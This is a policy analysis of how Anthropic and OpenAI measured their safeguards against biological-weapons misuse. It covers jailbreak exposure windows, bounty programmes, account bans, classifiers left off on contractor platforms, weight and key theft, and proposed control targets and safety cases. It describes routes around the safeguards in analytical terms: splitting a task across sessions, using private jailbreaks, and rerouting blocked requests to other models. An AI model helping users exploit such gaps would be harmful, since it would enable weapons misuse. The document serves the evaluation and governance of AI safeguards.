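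Expert search times can't be used to estimate the missing interval between public jailbreaks, because that interval also depends on how many people are searching and whether they post what they find. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the UK AI Security Institute needed only hours to develop a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges, and days to extend it to longer tasks in which the model acts for the user.

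Even if jailbreaks are open on only a small share of days, a patient attacker can have a good chance of finding one. If jailbreaks appear at random every 30 days on average and stay open for three days each, there is about an 86% chance that at least one will be open at some point during an eight-week project. A short opening would be of limited use to someone who needs weeks of back-and-forth advice, but it could be enough for someone who saves up questions and asks them all at once.

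### Private jailbreaks and account bans

The forecast leaves out jailbreaks that never become public. Someone who discovers or buys one might use it for months without adding any days to Anthropic's figure.

Anthropic considered this unlikely because an attacker working alone would have to find the jailbreak well before the bounty participants, red teamers and hobbyists also looking, and a seller would need buyers who wouldn't report it, even for a reward. In February 2026, Anthropic added that many jailbreaks exploited overlapping weaknesses, so fixing known ones might also close some that nobody had reported. It said its bounty had averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025 and paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak.

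These numbers make it more likely that someone will report a given weakness, but bounty participants may not find the hardest ones. thezvi (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August report, that the UK institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. If one specialist team can find jailbreaks that the bounty misses, another could find them and not report them.

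A developer can still try to identify and ban a person using a private jailbreak. OpenAI banned every active red teamer in its two-day enforcement test, which shows that its process worked from start to finish on obvious cases. OpenAI didn't publish the number of accounts, so the margin of error is unknown. If there had been 16, the number of testers in its main expert campaign, catching all of them would still be compatible with a true detection rate of about 83%. OpenAI also didn't report how many harmless users the same criteria would have sent to review, or how quickly the bans followed the first harmful request. Speed is important because OpenAI's case for enforcement is that it can respond to misuse before severe harm occurs.

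Real attackers would be harder to spot than the red teamers, because they can mix harmful requests with innocent work, which the red teamers had little reason to do. Anthropic warned in 2026 that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. OpenAI has measures against people who use several accounts, but it reported no test of those measures.

In a more demanding test, the developer would give testers a working jailbreak and ask them to complete a project without being noticed. The developer could then measure what share of testers it caught and how many useful answers they had obtained before being caught.

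### The record since launch

Anthropic revisited its forecast in its February 2026 Risk Report, a public assessment of the dangers its models pose. It was not aware of any public universal jailbreak of its upgraded classifiers since May 2025. Its threat intelligence contractors had found none in private spaces either, but Anthropic conceded that they might not have reached the places where jailbreaks were circulating.

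Public jailbreaks seem to have been rarer than the forecast allowed for, but Anthropic said that jailbreaks found through the bounty and outside red teaming "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". The most recent one was still open. Anthropic gave no repair times but promised to return to the subject in its next Risk Report.

The absence of public jailbreaks over about nine months is useful evidence. If jailbreaks appear at random, seeing none in 270 days is consistent with an average of up to one every 90 days, at the 95% limit. Even at that rate, exposure would stay below 20% if the average jailbreak was open for less than 18 days, and below 10% if it was open for less than nine. This assumes that Anthropic would have noticed any jailbreak that became public.

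The dates of one later repair are public, although it concerned cyberattacks, not biology. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and by 12 June the US government knew that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. On 30 June, Anthropic announced a retrained classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but caused more false alarms in routine coding. The repair therefore took up to 18 days after the government intervened, compared with 1 to 10 days for the faster tier in the 2025 plan.

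The public could not exploit the weakness during those 18 days because Anthropic had suspended the model in response to US export controls. The suspension also cut off every legitimate user. According to CNAS, the severity of the jailbreak remained in dispute, and Anthropic described it as potentially narrow and non-universal. After the incident, Anthropic said it was setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

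A much longer exposure involved no jailbreak. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, says the biological classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so the traffic never reached any review system. Anthropic later searched the transcripts with a language model, had staff read a selection of those it flagged, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

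The forecast covered only public jailbreaks, so the incident does not contradict it. But Anthropic had said in its May 2025 report that it expected failures of its output classifiers to be rare, and that it would treat one as similar to, but worse than, a period when a universal jailbreak was available. By that standard, these contractors had the equivalent of a universal jailbreak for eleven months.

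The Next Web also describes a separate flaw that let a few contractors use models outside their assigned work. The flaw stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, the contractors could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biological classifiers to block their requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. If the flaw had been open for three weeks, those 90 minutes would be about 0.3% of that time, so a faster repair would have barely shortened the exposure.

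## Routes to harm that the published tests did not cover

The launch figures mostly concern a person who uses the guarded product, asks about the weapons its safeguards cover and needs help for a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI listed other routes to harm in their launch documents and explained why they expected little risk from them, but they published almost no tests of these routes.

| Route | Named by | Reason for expecting little risk | Published test at launch |
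|---|---|---|---|
| A little guidance is enough | Anthropic | Sustained advice helps far more | None aimed at this route |
| A different kind of weapon | Anthropic | Less likely than the weapons covered | Chemical weapons only, on earlier classifiers |
| A private or traded jailbreak | Anthropic | Others would find it first, and buying one risks detection | None |
| Misuse of trusted access | Anthropic, OpenAI | Vetting and security requirements | None |
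| Theft of the model | Anthropic, OpenAI | Security controls | None |
| Questions that look harmless, or answers pieced together | Anthropic, OpenAI | Classifier design; novices' quiz scores | One-hour quizzes |
| Disputed policy boundaries | OpenAI | The policy errs towards refusing | None |
| Text visible before the final block | OpenAI | Too little detail to be useful | None |
| Classifiers not running | Anthropic | Rare | None |

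### Short projects and other weapons

Anthropic set aside short projects because an attacker with weeks or months would gain far more from continuing advice than from one brief exchange. That is plausible if the attacker can choose between them, but the safeguards make continuing advice hard to get, so a brief exchange may be the attacker's best remaining option. Anthropic conceded that someone might use the model to make a plan quickly and then carry it out alone, and said it had no confident view of how likely this was.

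Some evidence suggests that short sessions were becoming more useful. Two virologists from SecureBio spent about ten hours testing ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI reported that they found it better than earlier models at handling complex, multi-part requests in a single interaction. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a reseller's customer who used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for research on dangerous viruses in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The application included the central hypothesis, the experimental design and contingency plans, which is a lot of expert planning for one hour, though still far from a weapon.

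Protection also depends on the type of weapon. AI for Less Suffering, an online collection of source documents, quotes Anthropic as saying it initially limited the classifiers to biological weapons because these "account for the vast majority of the risk". Even if that is right, it doesn't show how well the launch system would have handled a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic left such questions to the model's own refusals and its general misuse detection.

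OpenAI treated biological and chemical risk as one category, but its topic classifier detects only biology, so the recall figures for its monitors don't cover chemistry as a whole. OpenAI's threat model also included experts who use the model to make or alter a known biological threat. The company said it had mitigated this risk before launch, but its uplift test involved only novices. An expert needs less help and can spot the model's mistakes, so the novices' results don't show how much the model would help an expert.

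### Questions that look harmless

In 2025, Anthropic thought people were unlikely to get much dangerous help through innocent-looking questions, because it had designed the classifiers to block such attempts. A test would still be needed to show that the classifiers worked as intended.

In two of the cases Anthropic published in 2026, researchers used Claude to work on new toxins and venoms, and the classifiers hardly interfered. Anthropic said this was by design, since the classifiers were meant to keep novices away from known weapons. It also concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work, and so cannot allow all the beneficial uses while preventing the harmful ones. These cases show that a classifier can work as intended while people get help with research that could be used for harm, though they don't refute the 2025 claim about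 novices.

OpenAI was concerned that users might assemble dangerous information from harmless pieces over several sessions. Its one-hour quizzes were too short to test this. According to Anthropic, a weapons group in Yemen later used this approach with Claude, dividing its work on guided rockets and missiles so that no single session revealed the full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The case involved conventional weapons, so it doesn't show how well the biological safeguards work, but a biologist could divide up a project in the same way.

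To test this route, a developer could give people a long project, let them split it into questions as they liked, and have experts grade the combined result. OpenAI's expert red teaming partly resembled this test, but OpenAI didn't say how many of the 16 highest-risk submissions depended on combining conversations.

Disputed policy boundaries affect the measurements, because a monitor could have perfect recall and still let through dangerous answers that the policy wrongly permits. OpenAI considered this risk small because its policy was conservative and more likely to block harmless requests. That is reasonable for the policy as a whole, but a policy that is too strict on most subjects can still be too loose on one. Any high-scoring red-team answers that OpenAI allowed on review could be examples.

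OpenAI also acknowledged that forbidden text could briefly appear in a summary of the agent's reasoning or in the record of its actions before the system blocked the final answer, but thought the text would contain too little detail to be dangerous. A developer can measure this fairly easily, as Sharma and colleagues did for answers that their output classifier cut off.

### Trusted users, stolen keys and stolen models

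Exempting vetted researchers from the classifiers reduces wrongful blocks, but every exempt organisation is a possible way round them. An attacker could pose as a legitimate customer or steal a real customer's API key, the code that gives software access to the model. Anthropic thought its manual vetting, security requirements and monitoring made this unlikely. It didn't say how many organisations it had exempted or whether it had tested the vetting with false applications.

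Each additional exemption raises the chance that at least one exempt organisation will lose control of its key. If each organisation had a 1% chance of this per year, the chance of at least one loss in a given year would be about 10% with ten organisations and 63% with 100. The 1% figure is only illustrative, but attackers do steal keys. In a cybercrime case Anthropic described in 2026, attackers used a stolen AI key for about three weeks. Anthropic didn't say that this key carried any exemption.

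OpenAI's trusted-access programme was still in preparation when ChatGPT agent launched. It would give approved users detailed answers on dual-use biology but still block help with weaponization. That block would only partly limit the harm a dishonest user could do, because the dual-use category includes help that could enable someone to make a biological agent. OpenAI called the risk minimal because of its strict vetting, but the programme had not begun, so there was no record of how well the vetting worked.

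Someone who stole the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could run it without any classifiers, and the block rates would then be irrelevant. Anthropic thought its security would make this very hard for "the vast majority of attackers". But its ASL-3 standard excludes most threats from nation states and sophisticated insiders, according to another footnote quoted by AI for Less Suffering. These are the attackers most likely to succeed. Anthropic also expected to notice if a thief made a stolen model widely available, and to try to shut it down. That might work against a public website, but it couldn't remove copies that people had already downloaded.

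By August 2026, Anthropic's models were far more capable, but thezvi described its security for model weights as "still stuck at ASL-3".

### Platforms the classifiers did not cover

A block rate applies only where the classifiers are running. In May 2025, Anthropic committed to tracking its models on every product surface and testing whether the safeguards worked consistently across them. The eleven-month gap on its contractor platforms began that month. Anthropic later admitted that its February 2026 Risk Report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, and raised the report's risk rating from very low to low (details in The Next Web).

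Anthropic argued that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This argument relies on the same assumption about sustained help that Anthropic used to set aside short projects.

Anthropic's search for misuse also left most of the flagged red-teaming transcripts unread. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red teaming, and 62 from neither. Staff read the 62 and a random 30 of the 378. Yet Anthropic had concluded that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have given them the opportunity for misuse. Such a person's conversations would have been among the red-teaming transcripts. Staff found no misuse in the 30 they read, but at the 95% level that result is compatible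 with up to about 34 cases among the 378. There is no evidence of any such cases. The search would also have missed anything that Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere. This is a reason to be cautious about all the companies' figures, because developers normally test safeguards on systems where they know the safeguards are switched on.

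### Results and analysis that the companies withheld

Some of the missing evidence may exist in documents that outsiders can't see. The public version of Anthropic's safeguards report omits proprietary information, preliminary analyses and details that could help attackers. Anthropic also kept its detailed threat models internal, along with its account of how the safeguards work on other companies' platforms. OpenAI published a summary of the internal report that its Safety Advisory Group had used to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient.

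Companies can easily defend keeping a list of dangerous questions or the details of a jailbreak secret, but there is a weaker case for withholding the number of prompts in a test or whether Anthropic had tested the classifiers on a partner's platform. Readers of the public reports cannot tell whether a company withheld a reassuring result or never ran the test.

An outside reviewer with access to the full text can help, and Anthropic tried this in 2026 for its reports on sabotage by AI models. It planned to show some external reviewers the redacted passages and ask whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. The 2025 safeguards documents mention no comparable review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external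 review of the August 2026 Risk Report, which does cover biological weapons, but thezvi noted that it hadn't.

### Other models with weaker safeguards

A developer can improve its own safeguards, but it can't stop a blocked user from trying another company's model. How much its safeguards reduce the danger depends partly on how good the alternatives are:

reduction in risk = chance of success with the unguarded model − chance of success with the best option still available

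Suppose an attacker would have an 8% chance of success with an unguarded model and 1% with the safeguards in place. The safeguards remove seven percentage points of risk if the attacker has no better option, but only three if the attacker can switch to a competitor's model that gives a 5% chance.

In 2025, a user refused by one model could try another. SecureBio found that, on tasks that didn't require gathering and analysing many sources, ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had not classed as High capability. Grok 4 was available for six weeks before xAI's model card described its biology filters.

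Anthropic found direct evidence of switching to another model in 2026. Its classifier blocked every exchange connected with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The exchanges came through an unauthorised platform used by dozens of life scientists. The platform's developer had arranged for a competitor's model to answer requests that Claude would refuse, and the research continued despite the blocks.

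Another researcher turned to Anthropic's weaker models, exchanging thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 over several weeks. Anthropic estimated that the help was mostly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given. If Anthropic's judgement is right, the safeguards limited the harm. The company could close this route by extending its safeguards to older models, but it can't do that for a competitor's models.

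Models that people run on their own computers are even harder to control, because no outside company can ban users or make them keep a classifier running. One group that Anthropic caught developing electronic-warfare software was already using such a model alongside Claude.

Anthropic's safety standard defines harm as the increase over what attackers could do with the tools available in 2023, so Anthropic cannot excuse weak safeguards by pointing to a competitor's unguarded model. That is a sensible rule for holding a company responsible. But because the rule ignores what attackers could now do with other models, meeting the standard doesn't show how much safer the world has become.

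### No data on the attackers

None of the launch figures shows how many people are trying to build biological weapons, how skilled they are or how long they persist. Without this information, even a perfect measurement of the safeguards would not give a probability of harm. A simple model shows what is missing:

expected successful attacks = (people who try) × (share who use the model) × (chance of getting enough help) × (chance of then succeeding)

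The safeguard tests bear mainly on the third term, the share of the model's users who get enough help. If 100 people tried each year, half of them used the model, 2% of those got enough help and 1% of those succeeded, there would be one successful attack per century on average. If 10,000 people tried each year, there would be one per year with equally good safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that the risk could not be quantified from solid real-world statistics.

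By August 2026, Anthropic had also roughly estimated a different danger, that a well-resourced group develops and uses a new kind of weapon. thezvi reports Anthropic's estimates as a 1–10% chance that a given group makes an attempt, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon. Multiplying these gives between one in 200,000 and one in 500 for each group, a 400-fold range. thezvi thought the chances of an attempt and of use were too low, and asked how many groups there were. The estimates are judgements about groups and weapons, so better block rates would not narrow them much.

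Data from real users could eventually help fill these gaps. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But that search was not designed to find a novice working alone, the person the 2025 safeguards were mainly meant to stop. All five biological cases Anthropic published involved working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that any of them intended harm.

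Skilled attackers are also better at disguising dangerous work, so counts of blocked requests and banned accounts will tend to understate the share of attackers who are skilled. The clearest public example of persistence is the platform that rerouted blocked requests. Anthropic banned its accounts in May 2026, and the operator was back within days.

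## Whether the figures could serve as control indicators

A regulator or company board can't act on a 99.7% block rate without knowing how high the rate has to be. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) proposes a way to set such targets. The researchers, nearly all from the risk-management organisation SaferAI, adapted the method from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

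### From a tolerable risk to a target

The method begins with a risk tolerance, the level of risk that a developer must not exceed. Campos and colleagues prefer to express it as probability times severity per year. Where severity is hard to measure, they accept a limit on the yearly probability of a specified scenario, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. The US aviation regulator sets the tolerance for aircraft at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. No regulator has set one for AI, so the researchers want developers to publish their own until regulators act.

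The developer then turns the tolerance into pairs of thresholds. When a key risk indicator, such as a capability score, crosses its threshold, a key control indicator must meet its own target. In one hypothetical example, a model that scores 60% on a set of hacking tasks must have a specified level of security, which keeps the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. A developer that can't meet the control target must pause development.

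Any two of the tolerance, the capability threshold and the control target determine the third. A more capable model therefore needs stronger safeguards to stay within the same tolerance. Campos and colleagues noted that few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so in practice a developer can mainly adjust how capable its model is.

One proposal suggests two possible control indicators for misuse: a score on a jailbreak benchmark before release, or the number of jailbroken interactions per month afterwards. The monthly count would be a closer measure of real harm, but a developer can count only the jailbreaks it notices, so worse monitoring would make the number look better. The proposal also calls for a control indicator to express the combined effect of all the safeguards in one number, which OpenAI's separate scores for its model and monitors cannot do.

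### What a usable indicator needs

A published figure would have to meet eight requirements to do this job:

1. The quantity has a fixed definition, which covers the test material and what counts as a success.
2. The developer sets the target before it sees the result.
3. The test covers the version and settings that users get.
4. Readers know the margin of error or can calculate it.
5. A risk model connects the quantity to the harm.
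6. Testers can repeat the measurement often enough to notice a decline.
7. Outsiders produce the result or check it.
8. A missed target triggers a response that the developer chose in advance.

Campos and colleagues call for targets set in advance, risk models, continuous monitoring, outside vetting and a halt when a target is missed. They recommend setting the thresholds before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to compromise. Many of the 2025 figures are hard to interpret because they lack a fixed definition, a test of the deployed version or a margin of error, so control indicators would need these too.

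| Figure | Fixed definition | Advance target | Deployed version | Known uncertainty | Link to threat model | Repeatable | Outside check | Set response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block rate | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Recall | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| False positive rate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
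| Hours to a universal jailbreak | Partly | No | Partly | Very wide | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Vulnerability discovery rate | Yes | No | Partly | Wide | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Capability retained under a jailbreak | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Days exposed to a public jailbreak | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |

The false positive rate scores best in the table, although it measures inconvenience to users rather than protection. Cunningham and colleagues worked to a fixed false positive rate, and OpenAI worked to a minimum recall for its topic classifier. Developers can evidently work to numerical targets, but neither of these targets limits how many attacks get through. A safety target would still need to be paired with a limit on false positives.

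Block rates and recall are easy to remeasure, so they are useful for checking whether a new classifier is worse than the last one on the same prompts. They are poor targets in themselves because they depend so heavily on the choice of prompts.

The number of hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak is much closer to what the developers fear, and the UK AI Security Institute measures it independently. But each figure comes from a single search. If search times follow an exponential distribution, one result of seven hours is compatible with a true average from about two hours to about 280. A target of, say, 20 hours would be meaningless without many more searches.

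The vulnerability discovery rate has a published definition, and readers can calculate a 95% interval for it, but for Anthropic's January 2026 system the upper end of that interval is more than 200 times the lower end. A target for the rate would also need fixed bounty rules, since changes in payment can shift the rate.

The capability that remains after a jailbreak is more like a risk indicator, because it rises as models improve. A developer can use it to estimate how bad a breach would be, but has little direct control over it.

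Days of exposure come closest to being a control indicator, because Anthropic forecast that they would make up at most 10–20% of days. Anthropic also said it would consider costly remedies if public jailbreaks were available "far more frequently" than that. However, it didn't set the forecast as a limit or define "far more frequently".

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to show how a target could be derived. Suppose a regulator tolerates an added risk of 0.1% a year that a novice carries out a biological attack with a model's help. Suppose also that ten novices a year make a serious attempt using the model, and that each has a 0.1% chance of success after getting enough help. Then:

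tolerable share who get enough help = tolerated risk / (attempts per year × chance of success with enough help)

This gives 0.001 / (10 × 0.001), or 10%. The safeguards would have to keep nine in ten of these novices from getting enough help.

A matching control indicator would be the share of skilled outside testers who find a universal jailbreak of the deployed system within 480 hours each (12 weeks of full-time work). A jailbroken answer would count if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The target would be a share below 10%, with 95% confidence. Testers would be better at finding jailbreaks than novices, so the test would be conservative.

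If the true share were 10%, the chance that none of *n* testers succeeded would be 0.9 to the power *n*, which falls below 5% at 29 testers. To allow one success and still meet the target, the developer would need 46 testers. It would have to fix the number of testers and allowed successes beforehand, because adding testers until it passed would make the test too easy to pass.

| Target for the share of testers who succeed | Testers needed, if none succeeds | Total hours |
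|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 13,920 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 28,320 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 143,520 |

The easiest of these targets would take about eight times as many hours as Anthropic's red teaming of its January 2026 system. At $150 an hour, the testing would cost about $2.1 million, which a large AI company could afford.

Besides the hours, the indicator would have to require that the tests use the settings customers get and that the system refuse at most perhaps 0.1% of ordinary traffic. An outside body would write the questions, keep them from the people who train the classifiers, and publish the number of testers, hours and successes. If the system missed the target, the developer might block nearly all biology until a repaired version passed. Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 showed that a company can operate this way, though it considerably hindered biologists.

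OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 within three weeks of each other, so the result of a 12-week test could describe a version that no longer exists. A developer could reduce this problem by running the long test on each new generation of safeguards and a quick fixed-set comparison on each release. The indicator also assumes that novices must find their own jailbreaks. Someone who copies a published one skips the search, so the company would need a separate limit on how many days a published jailbreak keeps working.

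The larger difficulty is that the inputs are invented. Nobody has good data on how many novices make an attempt each year or on each one's chance of success. If 100 novices a year made an attempt instead of ten, the target would fall to 1% and the testing would take ten times as long. If a new model doubled each novice's chance of success, the target would halve.

### The argument over numerical targets

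This lack of data is Anthropic's main reason for not setting a numerical target. It also cited the wording of its policy, which required protections that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its models. Anthropic acknowledged that someone could read this as requiring protection against even unlikely paths to harm, or safeguards that never fail. It rejected those readings because the policy also called for monitoring and rapid repair, which implies that some attacks will succeed. It added that extreme measures could divert effort from other safety work and that their benefits might not justify them.

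These are good arguments against demanding perfection, but they are less persuasive against having any numerical target, since a target can allow for failures, as the aviation standard does.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. No company scored above 10% for numerical targets on misuse safeguards, and the researchers found none that specified a target such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. OpenAI scored 75% for describing in words what its safeguards should achieve, and Anthropic scored 50%. The researchers wanted measurable targets, arguing that vague commitments make it hard for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it has kept its promises.

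Campos and colleagues had made the related argument that a company that states no risk tolerance still has one, implied by its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't easily see it. They argued that publishing a number would also make it obvious if the company later relaxed its standard.

The low scores should be discounted somewhat. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI and based their criteria on its framework, so the scores partly measure how far companies had adopted the graders' method. The scores are also based on written commitments, and a company's practice may be better or worse than its documents.

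Their example of a 1% limit also shows that a numerical limit is of little use unless the test is specified. Anthropic's launch classifiers would have met the limit on variants of 25 biology questions, where 0.3% of prompts got through, but not on attacks from an earlier bounty, where 1.7% got through. A company that could choose its test after seeing the results could pick one that met the limit.

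The two sides are closer on the science than on policy. Campos and colleagues conceded that current methods cannot rigorously demonstrate that a control target keeps risk within a tolerance. The two sides disagree about whether a target is worth having before anyone can derive it properly. Anthropic's objection is strong if the target is supposed to prove that a risk is tolerable, but much weaker if the target is a minimum engineering standard that the company revises as evidence improves. Such a standard could show that a safeguard had deteriorated and require the company to respond, even though it couldn't measure the probability of an attack.

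### Turning red-team effort into a risk estimate

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, took a middle course. The researchers, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, described how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguarded model adds less than a set amount of expected harm, which they called *T*. The target applies to the estimated risk, and the developer uses red-team results to calculate that estimate:

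1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the path to harm.
2. Paid red-teamers try to get answers, and the developer records how many requests each person has fulfilled as time passes.
3. The developer doesn't ban these testers during the main test. It adds time for each ban they would have received, using a separate test of how long it takes to get a new account.
4. Experts estimate how many novices make an attempt each year, how long they persist, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time without the model and with an unguarded version.
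5. The developer combines these numbers and checks whether the added risk is below *T*.

The model treats safeguards as a cost in time:

time to reach a given chance of success with safeguards = time needed with the unguarded model + time spent evading safeguards

The yearly risk is then:

risk = attempts per year × harm per successful attack × average chance of success

The average takes account of how long different attackers persist. Subtracting the risk that would exist without the model gives the added risk.

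Suppose an unguarded model would give a novice a 5% chance of success after 30 days, and evading the safeguards adds another 60. If half of novices would continue for 30 days but only a tenth would continue for 90, the safeguards would stop four-fifths of those who would otherwise have reached the 5% chance. If a novice could find a universal jailbreak in one week and keep using it, the total would be only 37 days, and the safeguards would deter far fewer people. Successful entrants in Anthropic's public challenge needed 50 hours on average, not much more than a working week, though most novices would presumably take longer. Bans and patches matter a great deal because they can force an attacker to search for a new jailbreak.

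The developer continues testing after release and promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within one month if the risk is forecast to exceed *T*. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated all the safeguards. The risk rose quickly, but with the example settings it still took three months to exceed *T*, so a one-month response would have been fast enough. A developer could use this method to derive a target for repair times from a threat model. Anthropic's published range of 1 to 10 days for quick fixes has no such derivation.

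In 2025, Anthropic set itself a similar deadline: if it learned of a change that could materially weaken its case for the safeguards, a designated officer would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. The officer had to judge whether a change was important enough, whereas the developer Clymer and colleagues describe acts when a calculated risk approaches a fixed limit. Anthropic's policy at the time also required it to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk. To meet this requirement, it listed things to monitor, including public jailbreaks and bounty participation, but gave no numerical limits for them.

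Clymer and colleagues called their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They said that some of its assumptions were false but that a developer could make all of them conservative. However, choosing the most cautious value for every unknown could cause constant false alarms. One assumption is that a novice gains nothing from asking more than a fixed number of questions a day, but someone with a short-lived jailbreak might ask everything at once. The method also suits only projects that need sustained help, because a developer might not respond in time to a threat that required just a few answers.

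The argument also requires the safeguards to stay in place throughout deployment. The proposed evidence was the developer's procedural commitments and a judgement that no outsider was likely to be both able and motivated to remove them. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, the biological classifiers were off for eleven months, though no outsider had removed them. A real safety case would therefore need routine checks that the safeguards are running wherever people can use the model.

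The main advantage of this method is that it makes disagreements more specific. Critics who think a developer's risk estimate is too low can dispute the number of attempts, the persistence of attackers or the red team's skill, and see how much each changes the result. They have much less to test when a developer says only in general terms that its safeguards are adequate.

### What the rules required by 2026

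The European Union's Code of Practice describes how companies can comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code is voluntary and companies may demonstrate compliance in other ways. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) on artificialintelligenceact.eu reported that the Commission was due to begin enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026.

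In the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise the importance of "continuously assessing" how well their safeguards work and accept that they will often need to use at least the state of the art. The first principle calls for repeated measurement but sets no pass mark. The second sets a relative standard, which rises if the industry improves but doesn't establish whether the best available safeguard is good enough.

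California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. Stelling and colleagues noted that it was legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law may give companies a reason to leave numbers out, because a missed numerical target would be much easier to prove than a failure to provide "appropriate" safeguards.

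The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded in 2025 often contained only one of the pair of elements that Campos and colleagues wanted. xAI defined the harm it aimed to prevent quite precisely, as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but scored 5% for its account of how it would treat risks. Meta promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining "moderate".

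As written, OpenAI's process comes close to using control indicators. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to identifying ways to measure each safeguard's efficacy and "an efficacy threshold". An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. But OpenAI published no such threshold for the reasoning monitor on ChatGPT agent, so readers can't tell whether a recall of 0.838 was high enough to pass. OpenAI also decides for itself when a model needs outside stress testing.

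The framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do this only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. A control target could therefore change because of a competitor's decision, even if OpenAI's model was no less dangerous.

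In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit the European and Californian rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The new document includes sections on risk tiers for CBRN weapons and on how the company decides whether a systemic risk is acceptable. The forum essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticised the Preparedness Framework for not discussing what level of assurance would suffice. That criticism concerned safeguards against misaligned models, but it also applies to misuse safeguards, because the reasoning monitor has no stated threshold.

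Anthropic's commitments have changed more. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the company's policy promised a pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Campos and colleagues recommend this kind of response to a missed target. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Under its original plan, Anthropic had recognised that some later goals, such as high robustness against misuse by states, would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to reach alone. It had hoped to coordinate with governments by the time those goals mattered.

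Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For biological and chemical weapons, this would probably include a strong case that the safeguards are hard to bypass reliably and for long. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it. The company acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and would like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

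Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months that discusses how effective its safeguards are. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's procedures, but does not review the results. The policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report's substance only in certain cases, such as when a heavily redacted report covers models that can automate AI research or when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review.

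The closest thing to a control target in the policy is a promise to keep classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". Anthropic could test this by having the same outside team attack the old and new systems under the same rules. It would first have to specify which system counts as the initial one, because the 2025 prototypes and the launch version differed in size, the weapons they covered and how much they refused. The promise also sets a fixed minimum for robustness while the models improve. If a new model doubles a novice's chance of success and the same share of novices get past the classifiers, the risk doubles even though Anthropic has kept its promise.
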